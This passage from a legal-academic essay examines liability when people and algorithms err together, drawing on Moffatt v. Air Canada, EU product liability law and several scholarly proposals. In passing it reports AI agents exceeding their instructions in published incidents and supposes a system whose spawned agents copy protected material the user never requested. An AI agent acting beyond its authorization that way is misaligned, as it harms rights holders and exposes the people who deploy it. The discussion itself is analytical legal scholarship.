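The second condition may be the hardest to apply. Beckers and Teubner object to strict liability because it would make operators pay for lawful as well as unlawful acts, so they need a standard that separates the two. For the flash crash, they suggest compensation only where the algorithms broke trading rules or other rules of conduct, and not for ordinary volatility. In the newsroom example, they say the group acted unlawfully although each individual behaved correctly, but they don't state what standard the group failed to meet.

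German law allows a newspaper to report a suspicion that later proves false if the matter is of public interest and the journalists took enough care. In the Panama Papers case, the journalists are assumed to have taken care, so the story could be lawful. The accused company would then have no claim against the hybrid either.

Beckers and Teubner use the idea of a "reasonable algorithm" for single algorithms, and the 2024 book devotes a section to it. For a hybrid, a court could similarly ask what a well-run investigation with these tools would have checked. But if such an investigation would have made a further check, the news organization was arguably careless not to arrange one, and an ordinary claim against it might succeed.

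The standard would matter most where the necessary knowledge is split between organizations. Suppose the software sometimes confuses companies with similar names. The producer knows this but has no reason to expect anyone to rely on the software for names. The journalists rely on it for that purpose and have no reason to suspect a weakness. Anyone who knew both facts would have added a check. It makes some sense to say that the investigation as a whole fell short even though no member did, but a court might still decide that the producer should have warned its customers.

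### Measuring shares and finding the edge of the network

Market share is comparatively easy to measure, because companies record their sales. Economic benefit is harder to measure, because a newspaper may gain reputation but no income from an investigation, and a producer may value the training data more than the licence fee. Control has no natural unit. A court could look at who may update the software, who may switch it off and who approves publication, but it would still have to turn the answers into a percentage. Beckers and Teubner name the two criteria but don't say how to measure them.

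The list of members also varies between the texts. According to Ochs, the contributors in the 2024 book are the operators, owners, manufacturers and suppliers of the technology. An individual reporter appears to be liable under the Yale article's list but not under the book's, unless she counts as an operator.

Neither list makes clear whether more distant contributors count as members. A cloud provider earns money from the investigation and could shut down its servers. A volunteer who wrote part of the software years ago is still a programmer, but earns no money from the investigation and has no control over it. Counting the volunteer as a member would hardly matter if each member paid only its own share, because the volunteer's share would be close to zero, but it would matter a great deal if the victim could demand the full amount from any member.

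## Does the law need a new collective actor?

Most newspapers, banks and hospitals are companies or other legal persons, so a victim can often sue the organization in which people and algorithms worked together. A company may have to pay for an employee's wrongful act, for organizing its work badly or for what it publishes. If any of these claims succeeds, the victim gains little from the law recognizing a second collective actor inside the company.

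In their newsroom example, Beckers and Teubner exclude claims based on bad work or bad organization by assuming that everyone involved took enough care. A claim over the publication itself is harder to exclude. In English libel law, for instance, the company accused in the story would not have to prove that the newspaper was careless, or show whether a reporter or a program made the mistake. It would have to show that the story had caused it serious financial loss or was likely to. The newspaper could then defend itself by proving that the story was true, or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Even if the public-interest defence succeeded, the company would have had someone to sue, and would have lost only because the law protects that kind of journalism.

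### A company answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

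Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

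Rivers found Air Canada careless even though the airline had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. He mainly reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. If courts infer carelessness this readily from a wrong answer, companies will rarely count as blameless and the responsibility gap will be small. But the decision carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

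The decision came after the Yale article, so any reply attributed to Beckers and Teubner here is an inference. They would probably say that a chatbot answering customers alone is digital assistance, not a hybrid. The airline would then be vicariously liable for the chatbot's mistake, even if it had chosen and monitored the chatbot carefully. For a hybrid inside one company, they could point to their exception for networks that a company coordinates by contract, which makes that company primarily liable.

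This is a reasonable reply, but it means that network liability and ordinary company liability would often fall on the same defendant. The main difference is that, under network liability, the victim would not have to prove that the company or one of its employees had been careless. A legislature could achieve much of this without recognizing a new actor, by requiring companies that use algorithms to prove that they took care.

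Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also question how large the gap is. They argue that harm is foreseeable if a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. Since AI agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, a company that deploys one cannot use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse. Similarly, a newspaper that knows classifiers sometimes mistake one person for another could hardly call a false accusation unforeseeable.

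Causing foreseeable harm is not always negligent, because courts also consider how burdensome it would have been to prevent it. Blycha and colleagues are also promoting their own system for registering AI agents. Still, their argument weakens the claim that autonomous decisions leave nobody at fault. They also mention California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. The state is suing over OpenAI's own conduct, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

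### Where EU law stands in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It explicitly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products.

Suppose a radiologist and a program overlook a tumour together, and nobody can tell who or what was mainly responsible. The patient would not have to show that the program's producer was careless. She would have to show that the program was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. Several rules would help her:

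- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the producer must disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- If she still faces excessive difficulties, for instance because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what she could not prove, and the producer can try to rebut the presumption.
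- The producer's liability does not shrink because somebody else, such as the radiologist, contributed to the harm.
- If several businesses are liable under the directive, she can demand the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law.

This is close to network liability with the producer as the hub, but without a hybrid. The main difference is that the directive covers manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, but not people who merely use the product. The radiologist and the hospital would therefore be liable only under national law. But a hospital that developed the program for its own use would count as the manufacturer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which would protect most volunteer programmers.

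The test for a defect can also take account of how people and software work together. Courts must consider a product's foreseeable use, its instructions and how any ability to keep learning affects it. If radiologists predictably stop looking once a program reports a clear scan, the program could be defective even though it ran as its makers intended. The patient would still lose if the program was as safe as people could expect and the error came from an unlucky combination of reasonable steps. In most cases, the producer could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

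The directive does much less for victims of a false accusation:

| | Patient with an overlooked tumour | Falsely accused person | Falsely accused company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the victim claim? | Yes | Yes | No, only natural persons can |
| Does the directive cover the harm? | Yes, as personal injury | Apparently not damage to reputation, but possibly a medically recognized psychological illness | No |

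The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not mention reputation. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. An accused person who became clinically depressed might recover lost income, but only by showing that a defect in the software had caused the illness. The story itself could not be the defective product, because the preamble excludes information.

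A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to a summary on EUbusiness, it would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims for any damage that national law recognizes, including harm from discrimination or breaches of privacy. Claimants would have had a right to evidence and an easier burden of proof. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it was likely to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

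The proposal could have helped the accused company find out whether somebody had been careless. But a claim would still have required somebody to be at fault, so the proposal would not have closed the responsibility gap. A falsely accused person or company therefore still depends mostly on national law, such as the law of libel.

### Rival answers to the same problem

García-Micó and Ochs reviewed the books, and Auer and Bora responded to Teubner's earlier work, so their criticism applies to the 2023 article only indirectly. Gerhard Wagner and Mihailis Diamantis had also published their main proposals before the article appeared. Applying these proposals to the newsroom shows what the collective actor would add.

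Wagner, whom Beckers and Teubner quote on the faulty traffic light, is mainly concerned with incentives. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), he argues that the manufacturer of a closed system is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. If robots became legal persons, they would shield manufacturers and users from liability, as companies shield their shareholders. Victims would bear the risk, and manufacturers and users would have no reason to take care. Compulsory insurance would pay only up to a limit. Wagner thinks legislators who want such a limit should introduce it openly, not hide it in the concept of an electronic person.

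This is a stronger objection to full legal status for hybrids than to network liability, under which the parties behind the hybrid pay. Wagner also allows an exception that is close to network liability. If users can build a robot from separate hardware and software, or change its safety features, a victim should not have to work out which component caused the accident. She could instead claim against a single electronic person, and its insurers would then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer, programmer or user responsible.

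A newsroom that combines software from several suppliers with the work of its own staff is arguably in a similar position. But Wagner's reason is that someone other than the victim should have to find the responsible party, which does not require the combination to have acted. Beckers and Teubner cite Wagner's *Robot, Inc* (2019) as an example of relying on economics alone, an approach they think gives relatively little weight to compensating victims. His 2018 argument partly fits that description, since he objects to burdening victims mainly because of the effect on incentives.

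Diamantis would keep the company as the collective actor and treat its algorithms as part of it. In Oxford Law Blogs' *problem algorithmic corporate misconduct* (2019), he explains that courts usually look to a company's employees to determine what it knew or intended. Algorithms are not employees, so a company whose algorithm trades on inside information may escape liability where a company with a human trader would not. He proposes treating both companies as having the same mental state if they behave the same way. He supports this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* with the philosophical thesis that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator.

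Diamantis's later paper, *Employed Algorithms* (2022), proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it, and that the company should then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. Beckers and Teubner also use control and benefit, but to divide the cost among several parties. If the software's producer gets most of the benefit and the news organization has most of the control, it is not obvious under Diamantis's test which of them employs the algorithm, or whether both do.

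Equal treatment would not help the accused company if everyone had taken care. If human researchers had sorted the documents carefully and still made the same mistake, an ordinary negligence claim against their employer would fail, so it would also fail if software had done the sorting. Diamantis's approach removes the legal advantage of replacing people with algorithms, but it leaves the victim of a blameless mistake without compensation.

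Beckers and Teubner support technology neutrality, but their rule for hybrids applies only where people and machines cooperate. If ten human researchers make an untraceable mistake together, the victim has no claim under that rule, but she might have one if software replaced two of them. Beckers and Teubner could extend the rule to purely human groups, since the philosophical case for collective responsibility does not depend on algorithms. But that would be a much larger change to liability law.

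Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, agree that modern AI closely entangles human and machine contributions, and in earlier work they even wrote of a "fundamental unmappability". But they want courts to use an AI system's features as evidence of human fault, without making the system a legal person. Courts would consider the system's pursuit of goals in place of intent, its ability to predict outcomes in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of the standard of care. They would then draw a causal graph to divide blame among developers, companies that adapt or deploy the system, and users.

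In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for copying, and nobody can sue the agents. A court using Mukherjee and Chang's method would examine the system's safeguards and the people who chose them.

In the newsroom example, a court could ask whether the classifier had any check for people with similar names and, if not, who decided to leave it out and whether the newspaper knew. These questions might uncover carelessness that a claimant would otherwise miss. But if the safeguards were adequate and everyone used them properly, a court using this method would presumably find no fault, and the accused company would again have no claim.

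### Can anyone separate the contributions?

None of these rivals compensates the accused company if everyone took care. How often that happens is unclear, since the newsroom case is invented.

Suppose the newsroom had kept every version of the software, every list of documents it produced and every journalist's notes. Investigators could replace one contribution at a time with a correct one and work out what would have happened:

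| Software's selection | Journalists' reading | False accusation? |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | As it was | Yes |
| Corrected | As it was | No |
| As it was | Corrected | No |
| Corrected | Corrected | No |

Here each error was a cause in the ordinary legal sense, because the accusation would not have appeared without it, though it may be hard to say which error mattered more. The accused company would still lack proof that anyone had been careless. It might also lose its claim under network liability, which applies only if nobody can establish causal links between the individual actions and the damage. Better records could therefore leave the victim worse off, unless Beckers and Teubner changed that condition.

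Such a reconstruction is much harder if the software has learned from the journalists for months. A different list early on would have changed which documents they opened, and therefore the later lists. Investigators can restart the software, but they can't return the journalists to what they knew at the start. The claim that contributions are inseparable is therefore most plausible when people work for a long time with a system that keeps learning, and least plausible when somebody checks the output of a fixed program once.

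Blycha and colleagues write that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it. This is almost the reverse of the association risk, because existing records may show what happened but not who should pay. But Blycha and colleagues also think courts will struggle to follow the evidence without new infrastructure.

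*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company using generative AI knows, which could serve as audit evidence in court. Such measures might show that a software producer knew its program confused similar names. Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *Moffatt*, Rivers accepted the customer's figure for the reduced fare partly because Air Canada could have supplied the correct one and did not. A court could similarly draw conclusions against a newspaper that had deleted its logs.

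Lawmakers could also require newspapers to name an editor who checks every accusation before publication. This might prevent some false stories. If nobody checked an accusation, the accused company could point to a specific breach of duty without tracing the original error.
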